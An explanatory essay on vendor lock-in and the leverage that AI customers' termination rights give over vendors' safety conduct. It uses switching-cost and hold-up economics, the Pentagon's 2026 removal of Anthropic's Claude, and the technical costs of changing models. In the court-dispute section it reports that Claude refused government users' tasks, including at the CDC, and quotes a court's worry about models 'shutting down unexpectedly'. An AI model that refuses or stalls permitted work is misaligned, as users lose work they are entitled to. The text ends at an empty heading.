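# Vendor lock-in and AI customers' power to leave over safety

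## When a right to terminate gives a customer leverage

Vendor lock-in occurs when the cost of switching keeps a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. Economists have studied it in mainframe computers, bank accounts and printer ink. It now matters to companies and governments that buy access to frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models on sale, from a few vendors such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Most of these buyers' software sends requests to computers run by the vendor or a cloud company, and the buyers hold no copy of the model themselves. The vendor decides how to test the model, which safeguards to put around it and when to withdraw it.

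A buyer may negotiate a termination right, a contract term that lets it end the agreement early if a stated event occurs. The event can concern the vendor's safety conduct, meaning what the vendor does about the risks of its models, including testing, safeguards, incident reporting and keeping its published commitments. For instance, a bank's contract might let the bank leave without paying for the rest of the term if the vendor conceals a serious incident. The contract then formally makes safety conduct a condition of the sale, but the vendor has reason to care only if the bank could really leave and its departure would hurt the vendor. A customer can therefore hold a termination right without having exit leverage, which is the influence over a vendor that comes from a credible ability to leave.

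Leaving is harder than cancelling a subscription because of what the customer builds around the model. The simplest piece is the prompt, the written instructions sent to the model with each request. People develop good prompts by trial and error on one model, and the same wording may work badly on another. A fine-tune is a version of a model trained further on the customer's own examples, such as ten thousand past insurance claims with the right decisions attached. The customer can take the examples to another vendor but not the fine-tune. Customers may also build agents, which are models that work through a task in steps, using tools such as a database or a code editor and choosing each step based on the last result. The code that gives the model instructions and controls which tools it can call is the harness. Staff also learn where the model tends to go wrong, and the company's accounts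 don't record that knowledge as an asset.

A termination right over safety conduct has force when four conditions hold:

1. The customer can observe the breach.
2. The customer can afford to leave.
3. An acceptable alternative exists.
4. The vendor would lose more by the customer's exit than by changing its conduct.

To use a right to terminate, a customer must know that the vendor has done something that triggers it. A customer notices a slow or expensive model within days, but it won't learn that a vendor has shortened its pre-release tests or withheld an incident report unless somebody discloses it. A clause tied to a public act, such as the withdrawal of a published policy, is therefore much easier to use than a clause about "adequate" testing, which the customer would have to prove from documents the vendor holds. The customer also needs an alternative vendor that can do the work and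 is better on the conduct in question, since leaving over weak testing doesn't help if the new vendor tests even less.

A customer's ability to leave can be unrelated to how much the vendor would lose. A small firm with portable software can leave at any time, perhaps without the vendor noticing, while a very large customer may be unable to leave even though its departure would do real damage.

### Switching costs, and why the opening price misleads

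*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the economics, says a buyer faces a switching cost when it would have to repeat, for a new seller, an investment specific to its current one. Examples include buying equipment, setting up a relationship, and learning to use a product. The survey separates learning costs, which a buyer incurs once per product, from transactional costs, which it incurs every time it switches. The distinction applies fairly well to AI. A company that has worked out good prompts for two models can switch between them without redoing that work, provided it keeps both sets up to date. It may still have to negotiate a contract and pass a security review each time.

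Farrell and Klemperer describe lock-in as "seldom absolute", and the evidence they collect is mostly about how strong it is. The closest case to a large AI contract is Shane Greenstein's study of US federal purchases of mainframe computers in the 1970s. An agency was likely to buy again from its existing vendor, even after Greenstein controlled for other factors that might have matched the two. The direct estimates of switching costs that Farrell and Klemperer report range from about 4% of the loan for Norwegian bank borrowers to more than the price of the box for American households changing breakfast cereal. They note that these estimates are flawed because they treat buyers as if they never looked ahead.

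Their simplest model has two periods and two identical sellers. Supplying the customer costs a seller *c*₁ in the first period and *c*₂ in the second, and a customer who bought from one seller in the first period must pay a switching cost *s* to move to the other. Sellers cannot commit to a second-period price. In the second period, the rival will charge as little as *c*₂, but switching would cost the customer *c*₂ + *s* in total, so the current seller can charge just under that and keep the customer. Both sellers foresee this profit of *s* and compete for it in the first period, which drives the first-period price down to *c*₁ − *s*. The early discount offsets the later markup, so the customer pays *c*₁ + *c*₂ over the two periods, the same as it would with no switching cost.

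*Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) reports that in most theoretical models, switching costs raise sellers' profits and lower welfare. Klemperer concedes that convincing field evidence is scarce, though the limited laboratory evidence supports this. Still, the way prices change over time matters to anyone reading an AI contract. A customer gets good terms at signing, when several vendors are bidding and it hasn't yet built anything on a vendor's product. Those terms are a poor guide to how seriously the vendor will take a complaint in the second year.

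Klemperer also notes that lock-in gives the seller power over the buyer unless the contract specifies all future prices *and qualities*. A lawyer can fix a price for three years in one line, but safety conduct is a quality with many parts, some of which neither side will have thought of when they sign. So if the contract fixes the price, the seller can still use its advantage of *s* to lower quality, and the customer will put up with any decline that it values at less than the cost of moving.

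Another difference between price and safety, seemingly an important one, is who gets compensated. In the model, the early discount compensates the buyer for the later overcharge, because both are money and affect the same buyer. The discount doesn't compensate people outside the contract who bear some of the risk from a badly tested AI model. Fierce competition for new customers may therefore largely fix the pricing problem and leave the safety problem unchanged.

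### Hold-up

The loss of bargaining power after an investment is called the hold-up problem. *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) illustrates it with a printing press. The owner installs the press for a publisher who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 a day and the investment works out at $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. The only other publisher who could use the press where it stands would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and offer little more than $3,500, and the owner does better to accept. The owner can therefore lose up to $2,000 a day. If there were no second publisher, the owner's fallback would be to move the press elsewhere for the equivalent of $1,000 a day, and $3,000 a day would be at risk.

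This doesn't require a monopoly. The owner may have had a dozen publishers to choose from before bolting the press to the floor.

An AI customer is in the press owner's position because its prompts, fine-tunes and harness are worth much less with any other vendor. But Klein and colleagues note that the press owner can also threaten the newspaper. A newspaper that couldn't quickly find another press would suffer at once if the owner withdrew the machine, so the threat is credible even though it is illegal and a court might forbid it. An enforceable contract does not remove the danger, because the damage occurs before the dispute is settled. They offer this as a possible reason why newspapers generally own their presses and book publishers, who can tolerate delays, generally do not. By the same reasoning, a customer that uses a model to catalogue an archive has more exit leverage than one that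 uses it to answer a customer helpline, even if their contracts are identical.

*Transaction Cost Economics*, Oliver Williamson's Nobel prize lecture in economics (2009), describes how competition among many bidders turns into an exchange between very few parties, both during the contract and at renewal. The cause is investment in assets that lose value in any other use. Some of this dependence is visible at signing, but some develops later as people learn by doing. A termination right that a customer negotiates in its first month is therefore likely to weaken as its staff get better at using the model, even if the contract stays the same.

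Williamson also holds that all complex contracts are incomplete, because people cannot foresee every contingency. Most gaps are harmless, but they matter when something large and unexpected happens between parties who depend on each other, as in a serious AI incident. Even so, following the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, he treats the written contract as a framework that seldom matches the working relationship but gives both sides a last resort, which limits what either can threaten. A termination right that is never used may therefore still limit what a vendor can threaten.

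A customer can also gain leverage in advance. Williamson observes that the parties can partly control how dependent they become, because they can choose a less specialised product and accept some loss of performance. Klein and colleagues expect firms that fear hold-up to make fewer specialised investments, or to keep standby facilities that would otherwise not be worth having. A standby supplier costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong.

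### Exit and voice

A dissatisfied customer can leave, or can try to improve the relationship through complaint, negotiation or protest. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit alerts managers that something is wrong but doesn't show them what, so an AI vendor that loses an account over safety may well attribute the loss to price. Customers who use voice can explain the problem, but doing so takes effort, and if they succeed, every other customer benefits without making that effort. Each customer therefore has some reason to leave the complaining to others.

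A complaint carries more weight when it comes from a buyer who could leave, and people who kept quiet because they felt powerless may speak up once they have an alternative.

Hirschman argued that exit and voice can also work against each other. In his well-known example of a declining public school, the parents best placed to press for reform move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people who would have complained. If its managers respond more to complaints than to departures, the school gets worse. Something similar could happen to an AI vendor. If every customer could leave easily, those most attentive to safety would presumably leave first, and the vendor would go on selling to those who cared mainly about speed and price. Hirschman thought loyalty could help by delaying exit long enough for people to try voice. A contract can create a similar delay by requiring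 the customer to give notice of the breach and allowing the vendor a fixed period to correct it before the right to terminate takes effect.

### The calculation in two steps

The conditions reduce to two comparisons. The first is the customer's. Its threat is credible, meaning that the customer would be better off carrying it out than dropping it, if

value of escaping the conduct > switching cost + loss from using a worse alternative.

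The value of escape covers whatever the customer would pay to be free of the conduct: the expected cost of an incident in its own business, legal exposure, damage to its name, plain moral objection. The second comparison is the vendor's. It gives way if

profit lost through the exit > cost of changing the conduct.

In an invented example, a customer pays a vendor $6 million a year and has two years left on its contract. It values leaving the vendor at $1.5 million over that time, but would lose $0.3 million by using the best alternative. It therefore gains by leaving only if switching costs less than $1.2 million. If switching costs $0.4 million, the customer gains $0.8 million, and its threat to leave is credible. If switching costs $3 million, the customer loses $1.8 million, and a vendor that can estimate these figures will ignore the threat.

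Suppose the contract obliges the customer to pay for the full term. Without a termination right, the customer would still owe $12 million after leaving, turning the gain of $0.8 million into a loss of $11.2 million. The right removes that debt but not the cost of rebuilding prompts, fine-tunes and the harness, so if switching costs $3 million, the customer would stay even with the right.

A threat to leave must also be conditional to influence the vendor, and this one is. If the vendor corrects its conduct, the customer has nothing left to escape, and leaving would cost even the mobile customer $0.7 million. That customer would stay, so the vendor has something to gain by changing.

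At a 50% profit margin, the $12 million of remaining revenue is worth $6 million in profit to the vendor. If changing the conduct would cost $50 million, the vendor would lose far less by letting one customer leave. Eight such customers are worth $48 million in profit and nine are worth $54 million, so it takes nine acting together to make changing the conduct worthwhile for the vendor. But acting together does not reduce what each customer loses by leaving. Nine customers that each face a switching cost of $3 million would lose $16.2 million between them, so a joint threat to leave would lack credibility just as an individual one would.

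The $6 million figure could be too low or too high. It could be too low because it leaves out renewals after the second year and the effect of a public departure on other buyers, which Klein and colleagues regard as a major means of enforcing bargains that are expensive to enforce in court. It could be too high because it assumes that the vendor cannot resell what the customer stops using. The press owner who lost a publisher paying $5,500 lost only $2,000, because another would pay $3,500. If new buyers for the freed computing capacity replaced half the lost profit, the vendor would lose $3 million per departure, and it would take seventeen customers to change its decision.

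The vendor can also cut its price, which would cost it less than changing its conduct or losing the business. A mobile customer gains $0.8 million by leaving, so a discount slightly larger than that, spread over the two years, is enough to keep it. Discounts for all nine would cost the vendor a little over $7 million, compared with $50 million for changing its conduct. On these numbers, the nine change the vendor's conduct only if they refuse the discount, perhaps because a regulator or their own public commitments require them to.

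## The Pentagon's removal of Claude, February to October 2026

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense decided to drop Anthropic, the only AI company then working on its classified networks, in a dispute over safety terms. Anthropic would not let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human confirming each one. The department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, found those limits too strict, but Anthropic kept both. The department gave itself six months to remove Claude and took about seven.

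### Two limits and a deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a trial court ruling from the Northern District of California in one of the two lawsuits that followed, the department and Anthropic had worked well together. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one and permitted offensive cyber operations, but it had always ruled out the two disputed uses. Those limits were only written terms, since Anthropic could neither see how the department used Claude nor block it.

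The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for giving staff access to commercial models. The department wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions, but not those on mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to cover. CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports the department's position that the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans and internal policy already restricts autonomous weapons, so a contract didn't need to mention either. If so, accepting the limits would have changed little for the department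 in practice. It objected to a vendor having any say, or as one official put it, to a vendor that would "insert itself into the chain of command".

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every AI contract. By mid-February, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), the department was pressing four leading labs to accept such terms. A day later, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) cited a source who said senior defence officials had been frustrated with Anthropic for some time and welcomed the chance for a public fight.

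Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had "many other vendors to choose from", and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The trial court later pointed out that he was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential. The threat to compel supply also fits badly with his remark about other vendors, because a buyer that can easily replace a product has little reason to force its maker to keep supplying it.

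Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the classified networks. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March, and on 5 March the department's chief information officer told its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by 1 September.

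### What slowed the removal

The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal staffing, blocked Claude on the day of the president's order, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models from its systems within about a week. But the military kept using Claude. CBS News reported that the military used it in the strikes on Iran that began the weekend of the order.

Much of the Pentagon's difficulty lay in the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting made by the defence software company Palantir. Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows "built with Anthropic's Claude code". The model underneath them is apparently easy to replace. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that the swap takes minutes, and a source close to Palantir told the magazine that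 it is "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones".

That source was talking about installation, not the work around it, which Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who now researches military AI at Georgetown University, described. Staff have to disconnect each integration separately, and a replacement has to pass security review before it is used on a classified system. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Minutes and months are therefore both plausible estimates, but a customer can judge how soon it could leave only from the estimate in months.

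According to the court record, the cloud providers and the department tested the security of each new Claude model and ran their own evaluations before anyone could use it operationally. The evaluators wrote prompts that imitated real work and compared the answers with a baseline and with human responses. A replacement presumably needed the same testing, and in early March no other large language model was publicly known to be running on the classified networks. On 8 June, more than three months after OpenAI announced its deal, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements.

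Staff who had worked with Claude for months had also learned which prompts it handled badly and which answers needed a second look. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines, expected somewhat more of it early in the transition, because staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The heaviest users, who had built the most customised workflows, would be the most exposed. Switching models over safety can therefore make errors harder to catch for a while.

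Replacing Claude was easier for the Pentagon than it would be for many companies, in two respects. Kahn described the Pentagon's Claude as closer to a chatbot sitting on top of existing software than to an agent acting on its own, so there was probably less of a harness to rebuild. The department also had its own copy of the model. The Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it had delivered it to the department or its main contractor. The department could therefore keep using Claude while it prepared the replacements, even though it had publicly denounced Anthropic. A company that sends its requests to a vendor's own service lacks this protection, as customers of two Claude models found when they lost access for three weeks in June 2026.

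Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help move the department off Claude if it wanted another vendor. The president nevertheless threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic wasn't helpful during the phase-out. The government was worried about losing Claude, much as the newspaper in Klein and colleagues' example was worried about losing its press, but it responded with threats that no private company could make.

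### Conflicting accounts of when Claude was gone

On 10 September, nine days after the 180-day deadline, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, told reporters that "about 90% has transitioned". He said that all the Maven and other Palantir work had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

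Several people, however, told the BBC that Claude was still in use until early October, including for military operations against Iran, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk (吳, 2026, *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*). A former defence official told the BBC that such tools are not plug-and-play and that removing one after integration is painful. The BBC also reported the department's confirmation that it had stopped using Claude. *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic* (Ferreira, 2026) covered the BBC's reporting on 5 October, 220 days after the president's order.

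The accounts could be partly compatible. An official might fairly say a platform has moved to a new model when a few of its functions still use the old one. But Michael said *all* of the Maven work had moved, so if the Iran operations the BBC's sources meant ran through Maven, either he or they are wrong. Michael and Palantir both had an obvious interest in making the exit look smooth. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS in October that the Pentagon no longer used Anthropic's models and that the change had not hampered operations. The BBC's sources were anonymous, so their interests are harder to judge.

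The removal ran late whichever account is right, because even Michael's figure leaves about a tenth of the work on Claude after the deadline. Progress was also uneven. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven* that, as early as 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel had ruled out using Claude within Maven.

It is less clear whether the replacements work as well. Michael claimed that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Another official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed restrictions on GenAI.mil, where staff could not build agents or connect the model to their inboxes, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

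### Four contracts and one working model

By July 2025 the department had contracts with four AI vendors (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI), but Michael told reporters in September 2026 that one of its mistakes had been that it "was solely reliant on one model".

Both descriptions are accurate. A second source is another supplier that the customer has already approved and tested for the work, and the department had none for its classified work. With the other three contracts in place, the department didn't have to find a vendor and negotiate terms first, but it still had to approve the models for classified systems, test them on military tasks, rework the prompts in Maven and train the staff. Hegseth's "many other vendors" existed in February, but they could not have taken over the work on the day of his deadline.

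A company that has contracts with several AI vendors may still be unable to leave one of them. The contracts show only how many vendors are willing to sell to it. Its ability to leave depends on how much of each workload a second model could take over within a week. For the Pentagon's classified work, that share seems to have been close to zero.

Michael wanted several models for a reason unrelated to the dispute. He said that if the military's only model had fallen behind its competitors, the military would have been stuck with an inferior tool. That risk makes a standby supplier easier to justify than the risk of a dispute over terms does, because one vendor overtakes another every few months, while a dispute might never happen.

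Some contractors had more choice. Lockheed Martin, the largest US defence company, told the Associated Press that it expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on a single vendor for any portion of its work (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). This was the company's own account, given in the week of the announcement. Trade associations for government contractors later told the court that their members faced terminated contracts and disrupted workflows, and had to re-engineer products to keep their military business.

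Even software designed to run on any model didn't remove the problem entirely, because switching could still mean using a worse model. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Clash With Pentagon Puts Legal Tech Vendors on Edge* (2026) found that most makers of legal AI tools could use several vendors' models, but many had a favourite. Scott Stevenson, who runs the contract-drafting company Spellbook, thought Claude was probably the best model for legal work and said that falling back to another would be disruptive. The head of another company, August, said its software could change models without interrupting service, but he described the alternatives as inferior.

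### Ending a contract and barring a supplier

An ordinary customer that exercises a termination right stops paying and takes its business elsewhere, and the government could have done the same. The Northern District of California called the Pentagon "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The court's preliminary injunction of 26 March blocked the measures against Anthropic but expressly allowed the Pentagon to move to other vendors by lawful means. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, likewise contrasts the Pentagon's approach with winding down the relationship "through ordinary procurement channels".

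The government went well beyond that. It used two statutes to exclude Anthropic from military supply chains, including as a subcontractor, and the president and Hegseth each also issued a broader ban. The measures differed in scope and had different outcomes in court.

| Measure | What it covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing another vendor | The department's own use of Claude | Anthropic did not dispute it |
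| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Anthropic's products in national security systems, supplied directly or through contractors | Northern District of California ruled it unlawful, 27 August |
| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Anthropic's contracts with the department, and subcontracts using it for the department's work | D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) upheld it, 25 September |
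| The president's order | Use of Anthropic's technology by all federal agencies | Northern District of California ruled it unlawful, 27 August |
| Hegseth's announcement | All business between military contractors and Anthropic, military or not | Northern District of California ruled it unlawful, 27 August |

There were two cases because Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, sole power to review exclusions under § 4713. That court had refused to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during a war. In September the court ruled for the department, two to one.

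The two courts disagreed about why the government had acted. The trial court found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment. It noted that Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, to say "we are very close here" on a contract. The D.C. Circuit held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that the department considered essential, not for the company's views on regulation.

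The courts also disagreed about the risk. The D.C. Circuit worried about restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which it said had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The trial court had examined the refusals that the government cited most, which happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency had been using the commercial model instead of the version for national security users, and Anthropic had helped fix the problem. But the finding that Anthropic could not interfere with a deployed model doesn't fully answer the D.C. Circuit's concern, because a deployed copy keeps the behaviour it learned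 in training.

On this view, Anthropic's safeguards made Claude unsafe to rely on. A termination clause that lets the customer leave if a model is "unsafe" could cover a model that refuses too much as easily as one that refuses too little, so a customer that cares about only one of these should specify which.

After the September ruling, Anthropic said it might ask the full D.C. Circuit to review the decision. In October, a bipartisan group of 17 former officials asked the court to reconsider (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*). They warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors".

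### Why the exit did not move Anthropic

The department judged that carrying out its threat to drop Anthropic was worth a seven-month migration, because it would be free of the two limits and of a vendor that might insist on others. It may also have expected a benefit that a smaller buyer wouldn't get. It was asking the other three labs for the same wording, and dropping Anthropic showed them that they could lose its business too if they refused.

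The calculation came out differently for the vendor. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Bloomberg Government put Anthropic's run-rate revenue, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at $14 billion, so the contract was about 0.7% of the company's sales. At the 50% profit margin assumed in the earlier invented example, losing it would cost Anthropic up to $50 million a year. It would be strange for a company to give up, for that amount, something it described as central to "the very purpose for which our company was founded".

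The wider bans threatened Anthropic much more than losing the contract did. Anthropic told the trial court that if the bans stood in full, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's yearly maximum and about 14% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

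Those figures should be discounted somewhat, because Anthropic was asking a court for relief and had every reason to estimate high, and the March injunction limited much of the damage. Its lawyers may also have told it in February that the broadest measures wouldn't survive in court, in which case the refusal doesn't prove that it valued the limits at billions of dollars. Still, Hegseth had described the threat to Amodei in person three days before the deadline, and the company refused. Losing the world's largest military customer, which had powers no private buyer has, did not change these terms, so an ordinary company could hardly expect to change them by threatening to cancel its subscription.

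Pressure did have some effect earlier. Anthropic gave up most of its military usage restrictions during the negotiations, before anyone had set a deadline. It isn't clear how much it did so because it feared losing the account and how much because it thought those restrictions mattered less. A vendor that holds firm on two terms may still have conceded a good deal on the others, which a count of cancelled contracts would miss.

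The department also obtained the terms it wanted from OpenAI, at least initially. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the demand for operational flexibility, then hurriedly added surveillance protections after a backlash from its staff and the public. O'Brien and Toropin report that OpenAI says it sought similar protections from the start and later had to amend the agreement. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in the deal as "safety theater". If the amended protections bind the military, the department migrated and still accepted some of the terms it had refused to sign with Anthropic. If they don't, it moved the work to a vendor with weaker limits.

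A customer's power to leave can therefore weaken safety terms as well as strengthen them, depending on what the customer wants, and the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions. Portable prompts and an approved second vendor would have helped it leave faster, just as they would help a hospital leave a vendor over poor testing.

Vendors may find it easier to remove a limit on use than to add safety measures. The limits in this dispute were clauses in a usage policy, so a competitor could meet the Pentagon's terms by agreeing to different wording. A customer that wants longer testing before each release is asking the vendor to spend money and delay its products. Other things being equal, threatening to leave should therefore work better for customers who want a limit removed, unless the vendor cares about the limit for reasons other than profit, as Anthropic seems to have done.

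## What must be rebuilt when an application changes models

Installing another model in the Pentagon's Maven platform was reportedly simple, but removing Claude from the department took about seven months. For companies, too, installing a model is easier than making an application work with it. A developer can often switch an application to a new model by changing one line of code, but whether the application still works depends on how closely its builders tailored everything else to the old model.

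### Settings, formats and prompts

Each request to a model includes parameters, or settings such as the maximum length of the answer, and models differ in which ones they accept. In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) found that changing the model's name in the code was sometimes not enough, because the replacement rejected a parameter that the old model had accepted. Such failures are usually easy to fix, since the request returns an error that lets a developer see the cause.

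Many applications pass the model's answer to another program that expects a fixed structure, such as XML or JSON, so an answer that a person can read easily may still break the application. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* how their employer, the customer-service software company Verint, looked for a replacement model. Verint dropped two OpenAI models because neither could consistently produce the XML its product needed. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, but adding a few examples to the prompt fixed it.

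Prompts are harder to move because a prompt that doesn't suit the new model still produces answers, and only some of them are wrong. In 2023 the software company Tursio built a product that turns business users' questions into database queries. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k, and Tursio adjusted the prompts until every test passed. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that with the same prompts, 98% of the tests passed on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. The old model had been filling in details that the prompts didn't specify. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally, so when a user asked for figures "over time", it didn't sort the results by date. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks that the next program couldn't read.

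A drop of two or three points was enough to fail Tursio's automated checks. The team rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and worked examples, expanding them from a few lines to a page, and all the tests passed again on GPT-4.1. The first migration took a couple of months. Tripathi and colleagues say that a written procedure and a new set of 110 test questions cut the time to a couple of weeks. The team could see which tests were failing while it rewrote the prompts, which weakens the perfect score as evidence. All three models also came from OpenAI, so Tursio's experience is only weak evidence about moving to a competitor.

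In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse a model performs with a prompt optimized for another vendor's model. They searched for the best prompt for each model on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and then exchanged the prompts. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B solved 79.5% of the problems with its own best prompt but only 68.7% with GPT-5's. GPT-5's score fell less, from 99.4% with its own prompt to 97.0% with Llama's. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to differences in how vendors train their models, including the text, message formats and human feedback they use.

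Prompts look more portable in other experiments. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that a prompt tuned for one model improved another model's chess puzzle results in 31 of 49 pairings and worsened them in 16. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found an average loss of 1.4% on a test of logical inference, with about 90% of answers unchanged. But both compared the borrowed prompt with the new model's ordinary starting prompt, which is easier to beat than the comparison Wang and colleagues used, the best prompt they could find.

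### Agents, fine-tunes and stored documents

An agent depends on its model at every step. The harness presents tools to the model in a particular form, controls how much of the earlier work it sees, and reports errors back to it. Engineers tend to design all this around the model they started with. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the document-management company Box, told the technology news site VentureBeat that after a change "a new model just maybe acts differently". According to *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026), Kus expects the harness to affect results more than the choice among today's frontier models. Box therefore tests models and harnesses in combination.

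The research partly supports Kus. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that the best harness for Claude, GPT and two other model families changed from one benchmark to another, and that the same model could cost several times more to run in one harness than in another. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness could reverse the ranking of models. But *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same harness. Those twelve models presumably varied more in quality than the leading ones Kus had in mind.

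Harness work may also matter less as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that an elaborate harness called OpenHands outperformed a minimal one by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet.

Average scores can hide large changes in which cases succeed. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) ran one Qwen model on 570 cases in two harnesses. The model succeeded on 75 cases only in the first harness and on 59 only in the second, so nearly a quarter of the cases changed outcome while the overall success rates differed by less than three percentage points. Some of those changes would have occurred between two runs in the same harness. Still, a company that checks only the average could approve a replacement that fails on cases that used to work for its customers.

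A company that runs its agents on the vendor's own platform doesn't own the harness, so leaving the vendor means replacing the platform as well as the model. VentureBeat's *Claude's next enterprise battle is not models, it's the agent control plane* describes a model as easier to swap than the system that runs the agents.

A customer that changes models has to redo its fine-tuning. It must train the new model on its old examples and check the result, and the new vendor may not offer fine-tuning for the model it wants. PayPal ran into this problem while building an agent that helps shoppers find and buy products. It moved to a smaller, faster model and fine-tuned it, which improved accuracy but not enough. Ren Zhang, its head of AI product, told VentureBeat that PayPal later decided to fine-tune less. Fine-tuning needs specialists, who have to repeat the work for each new model. PayPal was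 mainly balancing accuracy, speed and cost, but its choice also made it less dependent on any one model, which is the trade-off Williamson described.

Researchers have found ways to reuse some of this training on a new model. *Don't Start Over* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one for soft prompts, which are strings of numbers that a computer learns for each user in place of written instructions. Soft prompts become useless when the underlying model changes. A small network translated them for a new model with up to 98% less computation than retraining. But training that network requires access to the new model's internal workings, which a customer sending requests to a closed frontier model doesn't have.

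Many applications also search a company's documents before answering, using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let a computer find passages with similar meanings. A separate embedding model usually produces them, so a customer can often change its main model and keep the stored embeddings. A customer that leaves a vendor entirely may have to replace both models. Replacing the embedding model means encoding every document again, because a database cannot mix embeddings from different models, as *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) explains.

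Re-encoding 138 million documents took more than ten hours on eight high-end chips in that paper's example. The paper considers this cost prohibitive for frequent use, but a company leaving its vendor would need to re-encode only once. OpenAI's embedding models cost $0.02 or $0.13 per million tokens (a token is a short word or part of one), so most companies could re-encode their documents for very little money. A company in a hurry can keep using its old index at first. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) translated new queries to fit the old embeddings and kept 95–99% of the search quality, although *When the Bill Falls* (2026) points out that reusing the old index only defers the re-encoding.

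### Judging the replacement

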